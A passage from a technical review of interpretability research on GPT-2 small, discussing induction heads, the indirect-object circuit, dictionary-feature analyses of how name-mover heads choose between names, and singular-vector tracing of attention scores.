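These results could mean that a model has one induction behaviour that several heads share, or that it has many separate ones, such as one for "board" and one for "you". The number of token-specific features seems to favour the second reading, but if Luger and colleagues' objection to one-direction outputs is right, attention-output SAEs and Lorsa would produce such features in either case. The "board" feature fits this objection well, because its activation comes almost entirely from one head, which does the same kind of copying for hundreds of other tokens.

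Differences in where a head attends are better evidence of separate behaviours, because a single output direction does not force them. Prefix length is the clearest case, since heads 5.1 and 5.5 differ in their attention even without a dictionary. Subtoken induction also requires a different match. The case is less clear for the Italian unit and the one that follows "and" or "with", because their labels describe where they are active, and a general induction head could be doing the matching in all those texts.

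Lorsa can also make the opposite mistake and merge heads that work differently. It is trained to match the layer's total output, so one unit can stand in for two heads that both copy "you". Suppose that head 5.0 copied "you" after short prefixes and head 5.7 after long ones. Averaged over a million tokens, the two heads could still appear to contribute equally to the unit, even though they rarely acted together. Measuring each head's contribution separately for short and long prefixes would show whether the "you" unit combines heads that divide the work as those in GPT-2 small do.

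## Indirect objects: the signal that marks the repeated name

Head 5.5 in GPT-2 small, the induction head that specialises in short prefixes, also helps complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the second "John" it attends to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads do. Copying "went" would not help the model, which has to predict "Mary" after the final "to". Wang and colleagues found that the head's output carries information about where the first "John" stood, which later heads use to avoid predicting that name, but they could not work out what this information was. Kissane and colleagues split the output into features and concluded that it records whether the name came before or after "and".

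### The circuit on one prompt

Researchers label the important positions in this prompt IO ("Mary", the indirect object), S1 and S2 (the first and second "John", the subject) and END (the final "to"). They call it an ABBA prompt because the names, including the answer, appear in the order Mary, John, John, Mary. Swapping the first two names gives a BABA prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

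One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven classes that together do roughly this.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | S1 | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | marks "John" as repeated, and where it stood |
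| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | token after S1 | same as duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies | takes over if name movers fail |

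The previous-token and induction heads use the usual two-step mechanism, so the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". The duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads then move the results from the second "John" to the final "to", where they become part of the name movers' queries. The name movers therefore attend more to "Mary" than to "John", and copy what they attend to.

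The negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the model's prediction, which would reduce the loss when the prediction is wrong.

### Working backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues found these classes in reverse order using path patching. They replaced each head's output with the output it gave on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names.

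The researchers first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Patching this path for head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching it for 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The three heads that lowered it, called name movers, gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed the residual stream at a name through each head's OV circuit and then directly to the logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, gave a similar result when the researchers reversed the sign of their output.

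The researchers next looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries. Four heads, called S-inhibition heads, had a large effect, and patching all four together shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", so the researchers looked for heads that affect their values there. They found two heads that attend to the first "John" and two induction heads that attend to the word after it. By patching the S-inhibition heads' keys, they found three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, with less distinct attention patterns. Finally, they patched the induction heads' keys and found the two previous-token heads.

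The evidence is strongest for the name movers, for which the researchers tested attention, copying and the effect on the output. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, they showed where the heads attend and that their outputs matter, but did not analyse how the OV circuits write information about position.

The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference when every other head is mean-ablated. However, the researchers found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. In the worst case, the two logit differences were 3.09 apart, a gap almost as large as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. The model must therefore have other ways of doing the task, or of compensating for damage, that the circuit leaves out.

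They also used the circuit to design a harder prompt. If the model relies on detecting which name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With another mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the longer text alone did not cause the errors.

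*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) retested the later part of the circuit by swapping head outputs at the last token between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set of heads to reach the paper's 0.9 threshold was three of the four S-inhibition heads, and no pair scored above 0.466. This supports their role in choosing between the names but does not show what they write.

### What "position" could mean

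Wang and colleagues studied what the S-inhibition heads write by replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Some of these sentences used unrelated names in the same positions. Others swapped the two names in the opening phrase, made "Mary" the repeated name, or combined such changes. This let the researchers vary which name was repeated (the token signal) separately from where it first appeared (the position signal).

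| Repeated name in the altered sentence | Same position | Opposite position |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The original answer | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The numbers are average logit differences, and a negative value means that the model preferred the wrong name. They are close to

$$LD \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each signal is 1 if unchanged and −1 if reversed, and the token signal is 0 for an unrelated name. The average error of this formula is 7% of the original logit difference. Position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name itself.

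But swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening phrase changes several things at once. Between the ABBA prompt and the BABA prompt, the first "John" moves from the fourth word to the second, from the second name to the first, from after "and" to before it, and from six tokens before the second "John" to eight (counting the comma). The position signal could consist of any of these properties or a combination.

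Wang and colleagues expected the signal marking the repeated name to be mostly the distance between its two mentions. When they took S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening, the logit difference barely changed (3.57 compared with 3.56), which is evidence against absolute position. The longer opening didn't change the distance, the order of the names, or which side of "and" each name was on, so the test could not distinguish between these three.

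Patching the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from prompts where the repeated name was in a different position had at least 88% as much effect as patching the S-inhibition heads. Using prompts that changed the name but not its position had less than 8% as much effect. The induction and duplicate-token heads therefore supply the position signal but little of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads can presumably read the name itself at S2, since they attend there.

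### Which layers the dictionaries could reproduce

Kissane and colleagues had attention-output dictionaries for all twelve layers of GPT-2 small, and first tested which ones preserved the information this task uses. They replaced one attention layer's output at a time with its reconstruction, leaving out the error term, and measured the logit difference and the KL divergence (how far the model's next-token probabilities had moved). For comparison, they also mean-ablated each layer.

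| Layer replaced | Effect on the indirect-object task |
|---|---|
| 0 | noticeably lower logit difference |
| 1–6 | logit difference about the same |
| 7–8 | noticeably lower logit difference |
| 9–11 | higher logit difference, but relatively high KL divergence |

The increase in the last three layers is probably not an improvement, because the high KL divergence shows that the reconstruction changed the predictions in other ways too. Kissane and colleagues suspect that the dictionaries lack features for the negative name movers. These heads normally lower the logit difference, so losing their contribution would raise it.

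Replacing groups of layers together gave similar results. The dictionaries were good enough for the layers with previous-token heads (2 and 4) and the main induction heads (5 and 6), but not for layer 0 or the layers with S-inhibition heads or name movers. The researchers therefore could not trace a complete circuit of features from the input to the answer. They suggest that the middle layers use general features, such as "repeated token", while later layers need a separate feature for each name. Features for individual names would be rarer in the training text and so harder for a dictionary to learn.

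Reconstruction quality on ordinary text would not have predicted these results. By that measure, the layer-0 dictionary avoided 99% of the damage from zeroing the layer, more than any other, yet it harmed this task. The layer-1 dictionary avoided only 78% but passed, which is less surprising because none of the 26 heads is in layer 1. The passes in layers 5 and 6 are more informative because the induction heads in those layers carry the position signal.

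### Features that depend on "and"

Kissane and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the layer 5 attention output. Hundreds of features were active at the second "John" on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had only a minor effect, so the features seemed to capture most of what mattered in this layer's output.

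Two of the features mattered mainly on BABA prompts and the third on ABBA prompts. All three were active on repeated tokens. In the texts that activated them, the two BABA features seemed to respond to a repeated token that had earlier come before "and", and the ABBA feature to one that had come after it. The researchers described these inspections as shallow. They also found the same three features by path patching from the layer-5 features to the S-inhibition heads' values, as expected if those heads pass the position signal on.

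All three features come mainly from head 5.5. In both name orders, this head attends from the second "John" to the word after the first "John", so its attention pattern doesn't distinguish the features. In a BABA prompt that word is "and", and ordinary induction would copy it to the second "John", which could explain the two BABA features. In an ABBA prompt the word is "went", so for the same attention rule to produce the ABBA feature, an earlier layer would have to record at "went" that the name before it had followed "and". Kissane and colleagues did not trace how the ABBA feature gets its information.

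The features with the strongest effect in layers 3 and 6 also depended on "and", although the researchers had not looked for this property. The two layer-6 features respond to repeated tokens that earlier came before "and". The layer-3 feature is less clear. Its label describes a repeated token that was earlier followed by "and" or "or", but in nearly all of its strongest examples "and" or "or" comes before the earlier mention, as in "and Flores" followed later by "Flores".

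Ge and colleagues found a similar distinction at the same time, using different dictionaries. The one ABBA and one BABA prompt they compared involved the same heads but completely different features. In the BABA prompt, the second "John" activated an induction feature that raised the logit of "and", even though "and" does not come next. This fits the explanation that the head copies "and" from the earlier text. In the ABBA prompt, "Mary" instead activated a feature that seemed to mark the main topic of the text. Ge and colleagues call their account non-rigorous, and it covers only two prompts, but their result makes it less likely that the "and" features are an accident of one set of dictionaries.

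### Two tests without the dictionaries

Kissane and colleagues then tested whether the position signal depends only on the name's side of "and". They ran the model on an ordinary prompt but replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from an altered prompt. Neither test used a dictionary, so reconstruction errors could not affect the results.

In the first test, the altered prompt had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions of the repeated name. It kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". In the second, the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside". The first test preserved 93% of the logit difference and the second 43%.

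These percentages are relative to zero ablation of both layers at the second "John":

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{LD_{\text{altered}} - LD_{\text{zero}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{zero}}}$$

For example, suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the original run and 1.5 after zero ablation. Recovering 93% of the drop would bring it back to about 3.4, and recovering 43% would bring it back to about 2.4. So 43% recovery does not mean that the logit difference fell to 43% of its original value, or that the model got 57% of the prompts wrong.

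The first test is strong evidence against Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the signal is mainly the distance between the two mentions. But it kept the order of the names, so it cannot distinguish "after 'and'" from "the second name in the sentence". The other changes were less demanding tests, because Wang and colleagues' patching had already shown that changing the name in these heads' outputs had little effect and that adding text at the start had almost none.

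The second test does address this alternative, because replacing "and" with "alongside" leaves the order and spacing of the names unchanged. If the signal were only the order of the names, recovery should have stayed close to 100%, but it fell to 43%.

### How much depends on "and"

Kissane and colleagues hypothesize that the position signal depends *solely* on whether the name comes before or after "and". If so, a prompt without "and" should contain no position signal, so the remaining 43% needs an explanation.

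Some of the 43% could come from useful information other than position. "John" still occurs twice in the prompts with "alongside", and layers 5 and 6 may pass this on. Zero ablation removes that information along with the position signal, so restoring it would count towards the 43%. Zeroing an output can also disrupt later layers that rely on its average value, which would make almost any realistic output look partly successful. A better baseline might be the average output over matching ABBA and BABA prompts, which would keep the information that a name is repeated but cancel much of the difference in position.

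The remaining duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) are not an obvious explanation. They act before layer 5, so any of their output that bypasses layers 5 and 6 is still present after zero ablation and is already part of the baseline.

Another possibility is that the features respond in part to words that resemble "and". Kissane and colleagues repeated the test with five other replacements.

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference recovered |
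|---|---|
| "plus" | 67.8% |
| "with" | 46.9% |
| "alongside" | 43.6% |
| "," | 34.5% |
| "besides" | 33.2% |
| "including" | 28.9% |

The average is about 42%, so "alongside" was not an unusual choice. But recovery varied widely and was highest for "plus", which is close in meaning to "and". This would fit a signal that responds to words joining two items, and most strongly to "and". The layer-3 feature's response to "or" also fits this explanation.

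The "alongside" test shows that the order of the names isn't the whole signal, but order could still contribute. Some replacements also make the sentence odd, as in "When Mary including John went to the store", so part of the loss could come from this disruption rather than from the missing cue. Replacing a different word, such as "went", with an equally awkward one would show how much of the loss comes from the disruption.

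A more direct test would separate the order of the names from their position relative to "and". In "The dog and John met Mary at the store. John gave a drink to", "John" is the first name but comes after "and". The outputs at the second "John" should work like those from an ABBA prompt if the side of "and" determines the signal, and like those from a BABA prompt if order does.

The existing results support a narrower claim than the original one. In GPT-2 small, on prompts of this type, much of the position signal depends on "and" or a similar word, and little depends on spacing. The results do not show that "and" is the only cue.

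### Later studies of the same task

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly retested the "and" finding, although several have returned to the task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still defines the position signal as whether the repeated name came first or second. In the standard prompts, the first name always comes before "and" and the second after it, so a method can score well without identifying whether the model uses the name's order or its side of "and".

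In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features in the layer-8 residual stream that distinguish GPT-2 small's failures from its successes. The strongest was a feature for cryptographic keys. It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 93.3% of those prompts, compared with 7.5% of the others. Removing the feature lowered accuracy on those prompts from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of raising it, so the feature did not cause the failures. The "and" features have better support because Kissane and colleagues selected them by the effect of removing them, not by correlation.

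The finding also may not hold in other models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compared prompts that differ only in which name is repeated, and searched for small sets of directions that reverse the answer when replaced. In GPT-2 small, replacing 13 directions at the second mention of the repeated name met the paper's cut-off. Gemma-2 needed 448, and in GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.1 no set at that position alone was enough. Changing which name is repeated also changes whether that name first appears before or after "and", so these results do not separate the effect of the name from that of its position. But they suggest that some larger models rely less on information stored at the second mention, which is where both noising tests intervened.

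## Indirect objects: how name-mover heads choose between the names

The layer-5 features at the second "John" encode which side of "and" the name first appeared on. Name-mover heads act later, at the final "to", where they must use this information to attend more to "Mary" than to "John". Kissane and colleagues traced the information along one path through the model and decomposed that path's contribution to a name mover's attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

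### One path into a name mover's query

The path starts with the output of attention layer 5 at the second "John" (S2). S-inhibition head 8.6 attends from the final "to" (END) to S2 and copies some of this output to END. Name mover 9.9 then uses the copy as part of its query and compares it with the key at the second of the two opening names.

Write $a$ for the layer-5 output at S2, $x$ for the residual stream at that second opening name just before layer 9, and $A$ for the attention weight that head 8.6 gives S2. Leaving out normalisation, the path contributes

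$$s^{\text{path}} = A \, \left(W_O^{8.6} W_V^{8.6}\, a\right)^\top \left(W_Q^{9.9}\right)^\top W_K^{9.9}\, x$$

to head 9.9's attention score. This is an ordinary query-key product, except that the query side first passes through the OV circuit of another head.

Both $a$ and $x$ mix many properties, so Kissane and colleagues replaced each with its dictionary expansion. They used their attention-output SAE for $a$ and an existing residual-stream SAE for $x$. If $g_m$ is a layer-5 feature direction, mapped into the residual stream, and $d_n$ is a residual-stream feature direction, each pair of features has the coefficient

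$$c_{mn} = g_m^\top \left(W_O^{8.6} W_V^{8.6}\right)^\top \left(W_Q^{9.9}\right)^\top W_K^{9.9}\, d_n$$

Multiplying $c_{mn}$ by the two features' activations gives the pair's contribution. Each dictionary's bias and error terms add further entries, as in any QK attribution. Kissane and colleagues' product omits $A$, so it describes a feature's effect once head 8.6 has moved it, not how strongly the head attends to S2.

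### Eight feature pairs

Eight pairs, formed from four query features and two key features, dominated the resulting table. Two of the query features respond to a repeated token that earlier came before "and", and the other two to a repeated token that earlier came after it. Kissane and colleagues had already found three of these four by ablation. Both key features seem to be active on names that follow "and".

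The effect of these pairs depends on the order of the names.

| Prompt | Name after "and" | What the query features record about "John" | Effect on the score of the name after "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA ("Mary and John") | "John" | it came after "and" | lower |
| BABA ("John and Mary") | "Mary" | it came before "and" | higher |

Over 100 prompts, the eight pairs explained 62% of the variance in this path's scores. All the entries with an error term explained only about 15%, so the dictionaries seem to capture most of what varies along the path. Kissane and colleagues left the bias terms out of this calculation.

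The 62% may partly reflect name order. If the 100 prompts include both orders, much of the variance comes from the difference between them. Suppose the prompts are split equally, and the path's score averages −2 on ABBA prompts and +2 on BABA prompts, with a variance of 1 within each group. The total variance is then 5, and anything that predicts only the name order explains 4 of it, or 80%. The eight pairs could therefore reach a high figure without explaining why one ABBA prompt gets a lower score than another. An effect that is the same on every prompt, such as a general preference for names, would not contribute to the 62% because it adds no variance.

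### Raising "Mary" or lowering "John"

Wang and colleagues described the S-inhibition heads as removing the repeated name from the name movers' attention. The ABBA result fits this description, because the name after "and" is the repeated "John" and its score falls. In the BABA result, however, the path raises the score of "Mary", an effect that does not fit the description and that Kissane and colleagues call IO-boosting.

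The original evidence could not show whether the S-inhibition heads boost "Mary" or penalise "John". When Wang and colleagues patched these heads, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". But attention weights sum to one, so removing either effect would cause the same shift.

Because of the softmax, raising the score of "Mary" changes the ratio between the two names' attention weights as much as lowering the score of "John" by the same amount. Suppose both names start with a score of 2 and 20 other tokens each have a score of 0. Raising "Mary" by 2 gives "Mary" a weight of about 0.67 and "John" about 0.09. Lowering "John" by 2 instead gives them about 0.26 and 0.04. "Mary" gets about 7.4 times as much attention as "John" either way, but raising "Mary" also draws attention away from the other tokens. Since a name mover copies each name in proportion to its attention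 weight, raising "Mary" would add more to the logit difference.

The BABA result also undermines an assumption behind the original search. Wang and colleagues thought that the key at "Mary" probably contained little task-specific information because the name appears early in the sentence, so they concentrated on the name movers' queries. The query does carry the information about repetition, but the path can raise one name and not the other only because the key at the name after "and" records that it follows "and".

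Only the second of the two opening names can have such a key, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has not yet reached "and" when it processes the first. A simple explanation for the change of sign is that the key marks the name after "and", and the query lowers that name's score when it is the repeated one and raises it when it is the answer.

A prompt with a third name would distinguish boosting from suppression. In "Tom watched as John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", a signal that only suppressed "John" would favour neither "Tom" nor "Mary", while a signal that boosted the name after "and" would favour "Mary".

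### The same step in a second set of dictionaries

Ge and colleagues reached a similar account of the BABA prompt with separately trained dictionaries and a different way of choosing heads. They used a method they call Hierarchical Attribution to trace the prediction backwards through a graph of features, with the attention patterns held fixed, instead of starting from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had published.

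Hierarchical Attribution scores each feature by its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. During the backward pass, it discards any feature whose score falls below a threshold, so that upstream features get no credit for effects that pass through a discarded one. For example, suppose feature P adds 1 to the output directly and 3 through feature Q, while other inputs to Q subtract 2. Q then contributes only 1. With a threshold of 2, the method discards Q, which leaves P with a score of 1, so it discards P too. Standard attribution would give P a score of 4 and keep it. On 20 indirect-object prompts and across 30 thresholds, the graphs from Hierarchical Attribution consistently recovered more of the model's output than standard graphs with the same number of features.

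Ge and colleagues then expanded the attention scores of the heads that carried information in the remaining graph, because a graph with fixed attention patterns doesn't show how the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend.

On the BABA prompt, they found "consecutive entity" features at "Mary", which encode both the name and the fact that the previous token was "and". At the final "to", "consecutive entity association" features use the information copied from the second "John" and match the consecutive entity features in the name movers' keys. This is the same kind of match as in the eight pairs, and it also raises attention to "Mary".

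On the ABBA prompt, "Mary" comes before "and", so it has no consecutive entity feature. It instead has the main-topic feature, which Ge and colleagues call a "centered entity" feature. The query at the final "to" contains a matching association feature, and the repetition of "John" suppresses the association feature for consecutive entities. The name movers therefore also appear to favour "Mary" directly on this prompt.

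This does not contradict the ABBA result from the eight pairs, because the two analyses cover different key positions. Kissane and colleagues scored the name after "and", which is "John" in this order, while Ge and colleagues describe what attracts attention to "Mary". Both findings could be true of the same name mover, and only the difference between the two scores would affect its choice between the names. But Ge and colleagues point out that the centered entity feature contains nothing about the "and" that comes after it, so the match in the ABBA prompt is less specific. Another prominent name before "Mary" could match just as well.

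Their tracing also suggests how the ABBA signal reaches the second "John", which the attention-output features did not explain. They found features at "went", the word after the first "John", that collect information from several earlier tokens, mainly "and", and indicate that two joined names have just occurred. An induction head at the second "John" then attends to "went" and copies this information.

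The two analyses agree less well on which S-inhibition heads take part. Ge and colleagues list 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10. They leave out two of the original four, including 8.6, the head that Kissane and colleagues chose for their path, and add 7.6, which is not among the original 26 heads. Their name movers are 9.6 and 9.9, without 10.0. With only two prompts, these differences may come from the threshold or the particular sentences rather than a real disagreement. Ge and colleagues did not test the matches by changing a query or key feature and rerunning the model.

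### What a path through two heads leaves out

The original circuit has four S-inhibition heads and three name movers, so there are 12 two-head paths for each layer that supplies information at S2. Kissane and colleagues examined one of these paths for one layer, but layers 0, 3 and 6 also supply information at S2. Even if the eight pairs fully explained the path they examined, they could explain only a small part of head 9.9's attention score. Kissane and colleagues do not report how large that part is.

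Expanding the layer-5 output would also leave out most of the token signal (which name is repeated), because the induction heads supply little of it. The expansion would therefore mostly miss a match between "John" in the query and "John" in the key, however good the dictionaries were.

The pairs also don't explain why the name movers avoid the second "John". The analysis covers only one key position, the name after "and", and the second "John" follows a comma.

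The path shows that these weights and activations *can* produce a boost. To test whether the boost matters, a researcher could remove the two "name after 'and'" features from head 9.9's key at "Mary" on BABA prompts and leave its values unchanged. Attention to "Mary" should fall if the boost is important, but change little if the head relies only on suppressing "John".

### Features built from known attributes

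Both analyses depend on dictionaries whose features researchers had to label after training. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) instead chose the attributes first and computed a feature for each value of each attribute. This let them decompose a name mover's whole attention score into terms with known meanings.

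They described every prompt by three attributes: the IO name, the S name and the order in which the two first appear. For each attribute value, they averaged a head's activation over all the prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. The feature for "the IO name is Mary", for instance, is

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \operatorname{mean}\left(\text{activation} \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}\right) - \operatorname{mean}\left(\text{activation}\right)$$

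They then approximated the activation on an ABBA prompt about Mary and John as

$$\text{activation} \approx \operatorname{mean}\left(\text{activation}\right) + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}=\text{ABBA}}$$

Exactly three features are active on each prompt, always at full strength. Simple averages work because the three attributes vary almost independently across the prompts, so the S name and the order do not systematically affect the average over "Mary" prompts. If a head's activation contains no linear information about an attribute, the features for that attribute shrink towards zero as the number of prompts grows.

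Makelov and colleagues computed these supervised dictionaries from 20,000 prompts, for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the original circuit. Using the first, second and third names in the sentence as the attributes gave a poor approximation. Giving each name a different feature for each order made little difference, because the more complicated dictionary mostly reproduced the simpler one.

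Such dictionaries can reveal only properties that the researcher has chosen. The order attribute, like the position signal in the MIB benchmark, does not separate a name's order from whether it comes before or after "and", so the results neither support nor weaken the finding about "and".

### Which features meet in the score

The query and key each have an average and three features, so their product has 16 terms. Makelov and colleagues computed these terms for the attention of all three name movers from the final "to" to "Mary" and to the first "John".

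For head 10.0, most terms were close to zero. Apart from the product of the two averages, three kinds of interaction stood out:

- The S name in the query matched the S name in the key at the first "John", which lowered its score.
- Order in the query interacted with order in the key at both names.
- The IO name in the query matched the IO name in the key at "Mary", which also lowered its score.

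The interactions for the S name and for order are the token and position signals from the original account, now visible as separate terms in a name mover's attention score. The negative interaction for the IO name was new and means that head 10.0 partly suppresses the name it should copy. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 showed no such effect.

An invented example shows how head 10.0 can still choose correctly.

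| Interaction | Score at "Mary" | Score at first "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Order with order | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| IO name with IO name | −1.0 | 0 |
| S name with S name | 0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 0.5 | −2.5 |

The two name interactions cancel, so the difference of 3 in favour of "Mary" comes entirely from order. Makelov and colleagues think the real head also effectively relies on order alone to tell the names apart.

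They also traced where the query of head 10.0 gets its information. The S-inhibition heads supply the S name and the order but almost nothing about the IO name. Information about the IO name comes from heads 9.6 and 9.9, which copy "Mary" to the final position one layer earlier. What these two name movers write therefore changes where the third attends, so the three do not work purely in parallel.

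These terms cannot show whether order boosts "Mary" or suppresses "John". Each feature measures a departure from the average, so if the two orders are equally common, the ABBA feature is the negative of the BABA feature. Switching the order flips the sign on both the query side and the key side at "Mary", so the product of the two stays the same. The interaction between order features is therefore equal for the two orders, even if the head boosts "Mary" in only one of them. Any asymmetry would appear in the terms that pair an order feature with an average.

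### Editing one attribute at a time

A decomposition can look tidy without capturing anything that the model uses, so Makelov and colleagues also used the features to edit activations. To change the IO name from "Mary" to "Anna", they subtracted one feature and added another:

$$\text{edited} = \text{activation} - u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Anna}}$$

They compared each edit with a patch that replaced the activation with the real one from a prompt that differed only in that attribute. They edited the outputs of whole groups of heads at once, such as all the S-inhibition heads, and counted how often the edit and the patch led to the same predicted token. Edits using the supervised features matched the patch more than 80% of the time in every case.

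This is a weak test for the S name, because the unedited model's predictions often matched the patched model's almost as well as the edited model's did. One of the edits changes a name mover's queries and keys together. If both change from "John" to "Tom", they still match, so the head still avoids that position and the prediction should stay the same. The edits to order and to the IO name are more informative, because the unedited and patched models usually gave different answers there.

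Makelov and colleagues then ran the same test on sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders trained only on indirect-object prompts could change the order and, to a small extent, the IO name, but they needed more changes than the single swap that supervised features require. Autoencoders trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 or more features, and sometimes failed even then. They did about as well as autoencoders trained on the indirect-object prompts with their feature directions frozen at random values. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their autoencoders exhaustively, so better ones might do better. Still, these results are a reason to be cautious about Kissane and colleagues' path, which also relies on general-purpose autoencoders and has no editing test.

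### When the dictionary misses a name

The queries of head 10.0 carry both the IO name and the S name, and ablating either name's features changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet autoencoders trained on these queries found a feature for almost every IO name but for very few S names. Makelov and colleagues call this failure feature occlusion.

They counted a name as found if some feature reached an F1 score of 0.5 for it. This requires the feature to be active on at least a third of the prompts with that name, and at least a third of the prompts where it is active to have that name. The data contained 216 names. Across a wide range of settings, with dictionaries of up to 8,192 features and 100,000 training prompts, no autoencoder found more than 22 of the S names. More data would be unlikely to help, because there are only about 93,000 possible combinations of two names and an order.

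The likely cause is that the supervised features for IO names are slightly longer vectors than those for S names, so an autoencoder with a limited number of active features reduces its error more by representing the IO name. Makelov and colleagues tested this by subtracting a growing fraction of the IO feature from each query and training new autoencoders on the results. The more they subtracted, the more S names the autoencoders found. Artificial data made of two random vectors, with lengths matched to the real features, produced a similar imbalance when the researchers required a close match between features and names, but not when they accepted a looser one. A missed name may therefore still be partly represented in the dictionary, by features that do not match it cleanly.

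A missing feature would distort any list of feature pairs. In the invented example for head 10.0, suppose the dictionary has no features for S names. The list then contains the order interaction and the penalty on "Mary", but not the equal penalty on "John". The listed terms add up to 0.5 at "Mary" and −1.5 at "John", so the difference appears to be 2 instead of 3. The head also appears to penalize only the correct name for its identity, when it penalizes both names equally.

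If the missing −1 falls into the error term, the error entries will be large, which warns the researcher. In Kissane and colleagues' path, error entries account for a small share of the variance, which is reassuring here. But the dictionary may instead spread the S name over features with other labels, such as one for a group of names. The reconstruction can then be accurate and the error small, even though the list attributes the effect to the wrong property.

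The same queries also showed the opposite problem. Name order has only two values, but the autoencoders split it into ten or more features, each active on a small and mostly separate set of prompts with no obvious meaning in common. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting. Features from different training runs were more similar than chance would predict, so random variation in training cannot fully explain it. In a list of feature pairs, a strong interaction pairing name order with name order would appear as many weak ones, each absent from most prompts, and a ranking by average size could place all of them below a less important pair. Adding up the related pairs would restore the total, but only if their labels show that they are related. Singular-vector traces avoid both problems by taking their directions from a head's weights instead of a trained dictionary.

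## Indirect objects: tracing attention through singular vectors

Each attention head in GPT-2 small compares 64-dimensional queries and keys, so its QK circuit can respond to at most 64 independent directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream for queries and 64 for keys. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to factor a matrix, finds these directions and pairs each query direction with a key direction, with no training. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) uses these pairs to trace the indirect-object circuit.

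Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) had already proposed in *Talking Heads* that heads communicate through a few such directions. They found, for example, a three-dimensional subspace that GPT-2 uses to index the items in a list. But they chose one or two singular vectors by hand in each case, while Franco and Crovella wanted a rule that would work for any head and prompt.

### Slices of an attention score

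SVD writes a head's QK circuit as

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

where $u_k$ is a query-side direction, $v_k$ is its key-side partner, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the match between them. The query-side directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the key-side ones. The attention score then becomes a sum of 64 terms, or slices:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

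Each query direction interacts only with its paired key direction, so the attention score has none of the cross terms that arise between dictionary features. Franco and Crovella append a coordinate equal to 1 to each residual vector to include GPT-2's query and key biases.

Many slices make small contributions that largely cancel. Franco and Crovella treat as noise the largest set of slices whose contributions sum to zero or less, and keep the rest. Suppose six slices contribute 5, 3, 0.8, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.9. The last four sum to −0.2, and adding the 3 would make the sum positive, so the rule keeps only the first two. These sum to 8, slightly more than the true score of 7.8.

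On indirect-object prompts, the rule usually kept 20 slices or fewer, and often just two or three. It also kept few slices on 256 short extracts from general text. Each head used fairly consistent slices across prompts, and the number suited what the head does. Previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one slice, and S-inhibition head 8.6 on about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected of a head that must compare whole token identities.

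### Which earlier heads wrote the signal

To find where a signal came from, Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head wrote along the kept directions. If $o_i$ and $o_j$ are an earlier head's outputs at the query and key positions, its contributions on the two sides are

$$c^{\text{query}} = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k \cdot o_i \qquad c^{\text{key}} = \sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; v_k \cdot o_j$$

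where $S$ is the set of kept slices. The square root divides each slice's strength equally between the two sides.

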